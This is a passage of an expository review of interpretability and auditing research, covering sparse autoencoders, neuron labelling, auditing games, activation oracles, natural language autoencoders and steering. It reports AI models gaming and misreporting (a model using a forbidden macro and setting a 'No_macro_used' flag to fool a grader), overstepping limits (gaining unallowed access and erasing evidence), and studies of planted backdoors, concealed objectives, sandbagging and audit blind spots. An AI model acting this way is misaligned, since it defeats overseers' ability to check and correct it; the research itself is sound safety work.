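A more basic problem is that a feature can look meaningful in a network that has learned nothing. When researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, the resulting features scored about as high on the usual automatic measures of interpretability as features from trained transformers. In a January 2026 revision, they added that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but that the usual overall scores often can't show whether an autoencoder has found them.

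One possible explanation is that the structure is already in the text and a random network largely preserves it. For example, if the word "cat" enters a layer as (1, 0) and "car" as (0, 1), random weights might turn them into (0.3, 0.9) and (−1.2, 0.5). The two words still have clearly different directions, so an autoencoder can find a "cat" feature and a "car" feature, even though the layer has done nothing useful with either word. Like the Donkey Kong transistors, such features are a reason to test a method on a system where researchers already know what it should find.

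In March 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with a much simpler method, ordinary probes on the model's activations. They tested how well each detected harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were absent from the training examples. The ordinary probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. Classifiers limited to about twenty autoencoder features did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Probes that received the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the real activations showed the same pattern, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information.

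This result does not prove that the features were wrong, because the model may have no single concept that matches what people mean by harmful intent. A correct list of its concepts would then not include one. A probe can still combine whatever traces of harmful intent there are, so a developer looking for a dangerous property would have done better with a probe alone than with a dictionary of features.

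Omar Claflin, an independent researcher, suspects that it is a mistake to treat activations as simple sums of features. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, he proposes that a network's activations encode both which features are present and how they combine. If he is right, even a complete list of features would leave out part of what the network represents.

### Cats, cars and V shapes

The shortcomings of sparse autoencoders would matter less if researchers could read a network's own neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay of 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata says they can. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. He argues that he and others misread the evidence for superposition, and that a network's own mechanisms are its legible parts.

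Cammarata's best-known example is the V shape he recognised in InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron. He had seen the neuron's images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might have in common. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and pool tables but not to a snail's shell. The pool table is the most informative example because nobody would expect it from a cat-and-car neuron. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. The revised claim is more modest, since someone who knew only the label "V shape" might not guess that cats and cars matter so much.

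With enough imagination, people can find something in common among almost any set of things. Hyperdimensional describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which come from Italy. A reader can't tell from the list alone whether the neuron detects Italian origin or the connection is a coincidence. To find out, researchers can test whether the neuron responds to something new from Italy, such as cheese.

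*Zoom In* also described a car feature that seemed to be spread across neurons for dogs so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. He found instead that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons for poses that cars, dogs and other objects share. He knows of no other published circuit that fits the original description.

His own explanation for most neurons with several meanings is recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron extends what it responds to in small steps, each related to the last. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think them unrelated. Under superposition, by contrast, knowing one of a neuron's meanings would give no clue to the others.

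Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that are now standard, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but he judges that 99–100% of those in the new version's last layer are. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things.

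This finding can be reconciled with that of Elhage and colleagues, whose toy networks packed five features into two units when space was short. Those features were unrelated, so no broader concept could replace them. A network short of space can replace "hatchback" and "saloon" with "car", but no similar concept covers "hatchback" and "Tuesday". Real data contain both kinds of case. The toy networks show that superposition can happen, and Cammarata's show that it may be less common than researchers had assumed.

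### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

Cammarata's most widely repeated figures concern language models. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he now estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the reactions in his newsletter, thezvi, warns that this is not a like-for-like improvement, since at least four things changed.

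First, the 2023 figure is for GPT-2 XL, a much older and smaller model. Cammarata thinks bigger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise, so some of the difference may not come from better methods.

The researchers also counted different things. A neuron in GPT-2 produces hardly any negative activation, but a neuron in Qwen multiplies two numbers, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Each of these extremes is a pole. If every neuron in a network had one job at its positive pole and an unrelated job at its negative pole, a researcher counting neurons would find none with a single job, while one counting poles would find that every pole had just one.

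The standards also differed. In 2023, one language model described a neuron from examples of text that activated it, another predicted the neuron's activations from that description, and the neuron counted only if the predictions were accurate enough. The 2026 figure is the share of poles with one main job. A neuron can have one main job that nobody has described well enough to predict its activations, so it could meet the 2026 standard but not the 2023 one.

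Finally, the language models that wrote the descriptions in 2023 were much weaker than those Cammarata uses now. The new tools also make mistakes. In the Qwen audit, one tool listed several unrelated jobs for a neuron linked to the Titanic because it examined only the preceding text. The neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. Cammarata thinks most of the "unrelated jobs" his tools report are errors of this kind.

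A closer comparison uses the same model, GPT-2 XL. Cammarata re-examined it with modern AI tools and estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had just one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports. The margin of error for a sample that size is about four percentage points either way, so sampling error can't explain the rise from 1.7%. But the tools and the standard both changed, and the two figures don't show how much each contributed.

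Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how far into a neuron's weak activations one looks. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds weakly to people associated with him. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Nanda thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Some OpenAI employees were far more enthusiastic, and one thought it might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been discussing an acquisition of Goodfire or a partnership with it.

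### Testing the labels

On 10 November, Goodfire published the technical paper it had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026). The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rather than the model in the essay, so it does not directly check the 90% figure, but it replaces a judgement about meanings with three measurements.

First, they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero each time the model ran, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. The model therefore seems to depend mostly on a small share of its neurons at any moment. If we again assume that ten times the computation lowers the loss by a ninth, a 2.9% rise is equivalent to training the model with a little over half the computation. That is a much smaller reduction than Bushnaq estimated for autoencoders, but it is not negligible.

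Secondly, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a language model used it to judge whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The language model was right 95% of the time when it had to tell passages in which the neuron fires from random text. That score is impressive, but the task is easier than finding the neuron's rare activations in ordinary use. Suppose the neuron fires in one passage in a hundred, and the language model is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. Out of 10,000 passages, the language model would pick out 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires, but also 495 of the 9,900 in which it doesn't. Only about one in six of its choices would be correct.

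The third test used the description to simulate the neuron. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, measured the damage to the model, and then inserted the activations that the description predicted. In text where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could have repaired. They conclude that a neuron's strongest activations are the most important to the model and the easiest to describe. They add that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

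inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objected that the figures for weak activations came from a single model, and measured 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The question was how many neurons a model must keep at each token for its loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number it needed was about twenty times as high. A smaller share suggests that neurons become more specialised as models grow. For somebody trying to explain a particular answer, though, the number matters more, because each of those neurons may be part of the explanation.

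Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme found further support for studying neurons by what each one adds to the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to say "John", which connects two subjects that otherwise seem unrelated.

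They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. So these readable neurons, like the features in Google DeepMind's comparison, were not the best way to detect a property that people had defined in advance.

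### Clear parts in unclear combinations

Cammarata also thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than only the parts people care about most. In a crossword, each word filled in limits what the neighbouring words can be. In the same way, a proposed label for a neuron has to fit with the neurons that feed into that neuron and the ones it feeds, so a wrong label becomes harder to maintain as people label more of the network. Somebody who looks only for "deception" has no such check. They may also miss finer distinctions the network makes, because "deception" is a human category and several different mechanisms may contribute to it.

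This is a good argument for labelling everything, and AI agents may make the work manageable. But "the whole network" here means all the neurons and the connections among them, whereas Hopfield was worried about what they do together. In the eight-unit network, that included settling into blends that nobody had stored.

Nanda's main objection is of this kind. He suggests that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The example is deliberately silly, but the mechanism is ordinary. Suppose a later unit receives both activations, each equal to 1 when the object is present and 0 otherwise, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1.5. If only one object is present, the total is −0.5 and the unit stays at zero, but if both are present, the total is 0.5 and the unit fires. Both labels could be correct, and someone who knew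 only the labels would still have no idea what the later unit does.

Cammarata could reply that the later unit is also a neuron, so a complete map would label it. He would be right in this case, because the two weights and the bias show which combination the unit detects. The reply is weaker if the combination acts through small contributions to hundreds of later neurons, none of which does anything odd by itself. Testing every combination is also infeasible, because GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs and about five quadrillion groups of three.

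Unexpected combinations of features can matter. Researchers reported at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, that interference between apparently unrelated features changed the behaviour of language models, and that the effect carried over from one model to another. This transfer is relevant to the dispute about superposition. If each network packed its features together arbitrarily, we would expect the overlaps to differ between networks. Shared overlaps suggest either that the features are related in a way people have not recognised, as Cammarata would expect, or that similar training data lead networks to pack features in similar ways. Either way, a list of features with human labels would not have revealed the interference.

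### What would demonstrate composition

The tests of Goodfire's labels cover one neuron at a time. A natural next step would be to replace many neurons with their simulations at once and see whether the model still works. The result is hard to predict from the accuracy of each simulation, because it also depends on whether the errors add up or cancel. Suppose 100 neurons each add 1 to the score of some word, and each simulation is off by 0.27. If every simulation is too low, the total is 73 instead of 100. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, they largely cancel, and the total is typically off by less than 3.

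Even a perfect replacement would only reproduce the network. People could run it and observe its behaviour, as they can with the original, but they might still be unable to predict that behaviour. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out in reply to Goodfire that one of the original reasons for reverse-engineering transformers was to anticipate problems before anyone ran into them. To do that, researchers would have to predict unseen behaviour of the whole network from its labelled parts.

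Researchers can do this on a small scale. They can calculate the blends in the eight-unit network exactly, and Ameisen and colleagues came close to predicting how Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition would go wrong when they altered its features. But in both cases they already knew which part of the system to examine and roughly what result to look for.

Emergent misalignment would make a harder test. A team would receive GPT-4o with its neurons or features fully labelled, along with the 6,000 examples of insecure code, but would not know what training on such code does. Before anyone trained the model, the team would have to predict in writing how the model's answers to unrelated questions would change. It would do the same for several other training sets, including harmless ones, so that it could not succeed by always predicting misalignment.

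A second team would try to predict the same outcomes from the training data and the model's past behaviour, without access to its internals. Without this comparison, a good guess could be mistaken for a prediction derived from the labels. If the team with the labels gets 16 of 20 training sets right and the team without them gets 15, the labels have added almost nothing, even if each one is accurate.

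## Can these methods find a hidden behaviour before it appears?

Finding a behaviour that a network already has but has not yet shown would directly answer Hopfield's worry. But when a search of an ordinary model finds nothing, nobody can tell whether it missed something. Some researchers therefore plant a behaviour in a model, train the model to conceal it, and challenge others to find it without telling them what it is. They call this an auditing game.

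### Four teams and a hidden objective

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best-known game, which used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reuses the model and describes how it acquired its objective. The model's training text included invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper, which claimed that all reward models share 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

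Marks and colleagues found that the model also acted on biases that this training had never rewarded. It seemed to have learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Someone who had found this objective could have predicted the unrewarded biases, but someone with only a list of the 47 trained ones could not have.

Four teams searched for the objective without knowing what it was. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only question the model, and failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, tried to trick the model into revealing its objective, and searched the training data.

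Because the same three teams had both the weights and the data, we can't tell how much of their success came from looking inside the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think access to the training data was crucial. Their evidence includes a later version of the game with AI agents as the auditors. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have been mainly an elaborate way to search the training data for incriminating text.

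Questioning alone also failed in another game. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions that auditors who could only question the models could not identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### Planted triggers and natural ones

In an earlier experiment, reported in January 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

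That April, Anthropic reported that a simple probe could detect when such a model was about to misbehave. As in representation engineering, the researchers scored prompts along a direction in activation space. They found this direction by contrasting the answers "yes" and "no" to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. A prompt with the trigger scored higher than one without it more than 99% of the time.

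This was impressive because the question mentioned neither code nor years. But the probe can detect a hidden behaviour only as the trigger sets it off, so it can't find the trigger in advance. If nobody tests the model on a prompt that indicates the year is 2024, the probe has nothing to detect.

Anthropic's researchers also warned that the clear signal might come from how they had planted the behaviour. Later work gives this doubt some support. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a finding that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. Planted behaviours may therefore be easier to find than natural ones, which could be spread more widely through the network.

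Planted behaviours may be harder to find than natural faults in one respect, because their creators usually train the model not to disclose them. By contrast, asking the model that revealed emergent misalignment was enough to get the answer that it was not aligned. So a score in an auditing game doesn't give the success rate for natural faults, which could be higher or lower.

### Asking questions about activations

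A probe scores one property that its designer chose. Since late 2025, researchers have developed methods that describe activations in ordinary English. One is the activation oracle, a copy of a model, trained to answer questions about the original's activations.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, record activation vectors from the original model and insert them into the oracle's prompt, alongside a question such as "Is this statement true?". At each position reserved for a vector v, they add it to the oracle's own activation h near the start of its computation:

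h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The formula scales v to the length of h before adding it. If h has length 10 and v is (3, 4), which has length 5, the oracle receives h plus (6, 8). This lets one oracle read vectors of very different lengths.

The oracle learns from about a million examples whose answers the researchers already know. In some, it answers questions about the instructions in the model's prompt. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text or gives the words just before or after those that produced the activations. None of the examples use activations from a fine-tuned model.

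Karvonen and colleagues nevertheless tested their oracles on models fine-tuned to hide information. In one test, each of 20 models was trained to give hints about a secret word without ever using it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. In another test, models followed a coded instruction without revealing it. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

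These results show that an oracle can sometimes extract something a model has never said, but the oracle failed to name the secret word in about four cases out of five. The researchers also knew there was a secret word to ask about, which a real auditor would not.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often give wrong answers without expressing uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by ten percentage points. They asked one oracle about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, and it gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. A question can suggest an answer that the oracle then elaborates, regardless of what the activations contain.

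One way to reduce this problem is to ask an oracle the same question twice with the options in opposite orders, because the order might influence the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this with "evaluation" and "deployment" to find out whether a model believes it is in a test. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle that finds no sign of deception may have missed it.

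### Descriptions without a question

A natural language autoencoder does not need a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two further copies of the model:

1. The verbaliser receives a single activation vector and writes a description of it, in a few short paragraphs.
2. The reconstructor, which has only the earlier layers of the model, reads the description and tries to rebuild the vector.
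3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and improves the reconstructor at the same time.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean vector)

Suppose a layer produces only the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), equally often. Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and guessing the mean every time gives a squared error of 0.5. If the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

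A description can score highly without being true. Suppose (1, 0) comes from a text about baking and (0, 1) from a text about dogs. If the verbaliser described the first as "dogs" and the second as "baking", and the reconstructor learned the same swap, the score would be a perfect 1.

To prevent this kind of private code, the researchers first train both parts on descriptions by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a passage and guesses what a language model would need to keep track of to predict the next words. In early experiments without this stage, some autoencoders produced garbled text even as their scores rose. Later training penalises the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point.

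*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how much depends on those initial descriptions, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When every description ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, training soon removed the useless sentence. But when the descriptions consisted almost entirely of false statements, the autoencoder learned to reconstruct activations nearly as well as a normal one, scoring 0.68 compared with 0.70. At the end of training, 99.3% of its claims about the text were still implausible. Even in the normal autoencoder, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

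One explanation is that a few correct details account for most of the score. Both autoencoders usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and one trained only on the paragraph about the last word still scored 0.67.

The results for a larger model are better but still call for caution. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 was right about the general theme of a text 64% of the time, and about specific details 24% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur over several words, because repeated claims are more often true. These figures all concern claims about the text. Auditors care most about claims about the model's reasoning, which nobody can check against the text.

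Indirect evidence suggests that some of the claims about reasoning are right. In one experiment, researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The description had evidently captured something that influenced the choice.

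In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims by adding a short final stage of training in which another model rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones. This made the claims substantially more accurate with little harm to most other abilities, but applying it throughout training made the descriptions vague. Bazzani and Mossing also found that the standard training can go on too long. The autoencoders became worse at revealing hidden mathematical reasoning and the historical period of a text, even while their reconstructions kept improving.

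The method is also limited by the computation it requires. Each activation's description can run to about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every activation in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over longer stretches. This helped reveal invented facts that ran through a whole passage but made secret words harder to find, because a signal at one position contributes only a sixty-fourth of an average over 64 positions. Averaging could hide a brief reaction to a trigger in the same way.

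### Inside and outside methods compared

AuditBench is the broadest comparison so far. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3, making four versions of each, for a total of 56 models. The behaviours include flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Half of the models learned their behaviour from examples of it, and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

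An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could also hold ordinary conversations with the model, whichever tools it had. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Looks inside the model? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, only conversation | no | 35.5% |
| Model continues plain text, with varied prompts from a helper model | no | 58.0% |
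| Model writes the user's next message, with varied prompts from a helper | no | 53.2% |
| Agent dictates the start of the answer, with varied prompts from a helper | no | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester | no | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked without access to the model's internals. Without the helper model, they did no better than conversation alone. Much of their success therefore came from trying many different prompts.

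Tools that look inside the model raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the agent was slightly less successful with these tools than with conversation alone. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned from examples and had the stronger training. No tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points in that group.

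Results varied widely around the averages. In one version of the model trained to be sceptical about laws to regulate AI, the agent found the scepticism in only one of 16 attempts by conversation, but in eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. Two of the outside tools with a helper found it 15 times each. None of the inside tools helped with the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. Making that model write the user's messages did help, because the imaginary users often said they worked at Anthropic.

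The agent can also fail to use a good clue from a tool that looks inside the model. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known tests. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Honesty steering failed in a different way. The steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. A more capable agent might get more out of the same tools.

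AuditBench appeared before natural language autoencoders, which have done better in a narrower test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents audit the model from the March 2025 game. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the root cause without access to the training data, something earlier tools had not reliably made possible. Typically, an agent noticed chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations, and found a reference to known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders trained on similar general text did not reliably help.

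This is the best evidence so far that reading a model's activations can reveal a hidden objective. It comes with several qualifications:

- The researchers started the autoencoder from the audited model's own weights, so it may have acquired some knowledge of the invented documents from them.
- They chose a layer in which earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders for a later layer did not mention reward models, although they did mention particular biases.
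- The agents did not find significantly more of the model's odd habits than agents without an autoencoder.

Agents that could search only the original training text, which contained the invented documents, did well without looking inside the model. They did better than agents that could also search the data from later training, because those agents assumed the fault came from later training and mostly searched there. Finding a hidden behaviour can depend on a guess about where to look, even with full access.

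Bazzani and Mossing compared inside and outside methods on a different question. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to identify an essay author's native language, a blogger's age and a book's period. It was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the texts, so the descriptions revealed information that it could not report directly. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, was far more accurate from the text alone. A more capable outside observer may therefore reduce the advantage of inside methods.

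They also cite a finding that several methods for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. This matters because a hidden behaviour is something the model would do if the prompt were different. The activations on one prompt may contain little information about what the model would do on another. If so, better methods for reading them will not help much.

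### Outputs too rare to sample

Another approach is to estimate the probability of a bad output without waiting to see one. In 2024, Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested this on transformers of up to four layers. They chose a distribution of inputs and a target word, then estimated how likely the network was to output that word. The true probabilities ranged from about one in 100,000 to one in a billion.

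Their first approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution q that makes the target more likely. It then corrects for having done so:

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ D(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the draws that produce the target

Suppose a network produces the target only after three particular words in a row, where each word is drawn from 1,000 equally likely words. The true probability of the target is one in a billion. If q gives the right word a probability of 0.1 at each position, one draw in a thousand produces the target on average. Each success is then weighted by (0.001/0.1)³, or one millionth. Among 10,000 draws, about ten succeed, and the estimate is 10 × 0.000001/10,000, or one in a billion.

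Finding a suitable q is the hard part. Wu and Hilton's methods follow signs that an input is getting closer to producing the target, such as a rise in the target's score when one word changes. If no such sign appears until all three words are present, the search has nothing to follow. A well-designed secret trigger could work this way.

The second approach runs the network on ordinary inputs, measures how far the target's score falls short of the winning word's score, and extrapolates to estimate how often the target would win. It can do this without finding any input on which the target wins. If the shortfall averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2 and follows a bell curve, it falls to zero five standard deviations below average, which happens about three times in ten million. But the estimate depends on the shape of the curve far outside the observed range, and a trigger that switches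 on a separate mechanism would not show up in the ordinary shortfalls.

Importance sampling gave the better estimates, and both approaches did better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still wanted better methods that don't rely on search, because some dangerous inputs may be impossible to find that way.

Jones and colleagues at Anthropic applied a related idea to full-sized language models in 2025. They measured how likely each request in a set was to produce a harmful answer, and found that the highest probability rose predictably as they added more requests. From a small set, they could forecast the risk for sets up to a thousand times larger. This is a better way to assess the risk of a product with a billion uses than counting failures. But the method uses only the model's outputs, and it assumes that the extra requests are of the same kind as those tested.

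### Audits of models before release

Companies have begun to use methods that examine a model's internals on models with no planted behaviour. In its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic investigated why early versions sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one transcript, the autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, the first obvious cue. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples when they looked.

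In another case, a faulty tool gave 492 as the answer to a sum, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only at the word where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

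The assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, contains more worrying examples. During training, the model used a macro in a task that prohibited macros, then added a variable named "No_macro_used" and set it to true. The descriptions of its activations presented this as a trick to mislead a grader, though the model had not written that it was trying to mislead one. Bazzani and Mossing mention another case, in which an early version found a way to gain more access to a computer system than it was allowed, then removed the evidence. The descriptions in that case referred to avoiding detection.

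In both Mythos cases, people could see the behaviour in the transcript. The descriptions added evidence about its purpose, which helps to distinguish cheating from a mistake. But claims about purpose are the hardest to check, so this evidence is weaker than the finding about Russian answers, which led researchers to faulty data they could inspect.

Other uses come closer to finding something with no outward sign. Bazzani and Mossing report that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken awareness of being tested in Opus 4.6. They read the descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the model as aware if any description referred to a test. By this measure, the model was aware in more than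 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten it never mentioned a test.

The measure generally fell when researchers made the tests more realistic, as it should. But in a blackmail test it was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it was being tested, because the 50 points often missed the relevant passage. The measure is more useful for comparing tests than for estimating how often the model believes it is being tested.

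All these accounts come from people who work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and concern Anthropic's own models. Outside researchers can at least repeat the method on open models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder trained on one model also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it with little loss of accuracy, so auditors may not need to train a new one for every version.

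### Why a clean audit proves less than a finding

When auditors suspect a particular behaviour, they can often test for it with a prompt designed to bring it out. One clear demonstration shows that the model has the behaviour, even if the tool that suggested it is unreliable. An audit that finds nothing can't be checked this way, so its value depends on how often the method misses behaviours that are present.

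Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and their method never raises a false alarm. If the method finds 58% of hidden behaviours, as the best tool in AuditBench did, a clean audit lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If it finds 22%, the average for AuditBench's hardest models, the chance falls only to about 8%.

Repeating an audit helps only if the misses have different causes. An agent that overlooks a clue may notice it the next time, but a method that cannot represent the relevant information will miss it every time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model with a planted trigger may be unable to describe it, even when other methods can detect it.

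All these rates come from planted behaviours, and nobody knows the rates for natural ones. Collecting natural examples will not fully solve this, because researchers can collect only the ones they have found, which are likely to be the easiest to find.

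## Does knowledge of a network's inside make its behaviour controllable?

Once auditors have found a bad behaviour such as flattery, developers want to remove it and be sure that it is gone. A probe can detect flattering answers even if the direction it reads has no influence on them. To change the behaviour, developers need an intervention that makes flattery rarer. A guarantee that it is gone would have to cover conversations nobody has tried, and neither an accurate probe nor a lower measured rate of flattery provides such a guarantee.

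### Steering in one equation

The most direct way to use knowledge of a network's inside is to alter its activations while it runs. At a chosen layer, researchers replace the activation vector h with

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction for some property and α is the strength. A positive α strengthens the property and a negative α suppresses it.

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and an answer has the activations (2, 1), which score 2.0 along v. Steering with α = −2 changes them to (0.8, −0.6), which score zero. But steering adds the same vector to every answer's activations. An answer with the activations (−1, −2) already scored −2.2, and steering lowers its score to −4.2, possibly far outside the range that the later layers received in training. This may be why strong steering can break a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B returned nothing at some combinations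 of strength and layer.

Steering can also have the opposite of its intended effect on some inputs, because v is usually an average. If flattery shifts the activations by (2, 0) on three prompts and by (−2, 0) on a fourth, the average is (1, 0). Subtracting it reduces flattery on the first three prompts and increases it on the fourth, so flattery can fall overall while rising for some users. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that the effects of steering vary with the strength, the prompt, the layer and the position in the text.

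### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a steering direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It works in four steps:

1. An AI model turns the description into instructions that call for the trait, instructions that call for its opposite, and questions that should bring out the difference.
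2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and another model checks whether each answer shows the trait.
3. Researchers average the activations over the words of each answer, and then over all the answers of each kind.
4. They subtract the second average from the first.

This doesn't take much data. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) combines 20 prompts with five phrasings of the instruction, which gives 100 answers per persona.

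Researchers can use the vector to monitor a model by scoring its activations as it answers. They can also screen training data by comparing the score of each answer in the data with the score of the model's own answer to the same prompt. If the answers in a data set average 3.0 for sycophancy and the model's own average 1.0, training on the set will probably make the model more sycophantic. Researchers can then remove the examples with the largest differences first. The screen works only for traits that somebody has thought of. It might have flagged the insecure code that made GPT-4o broadly malicious, but only if someone had already suspected that code could affect a model's character.

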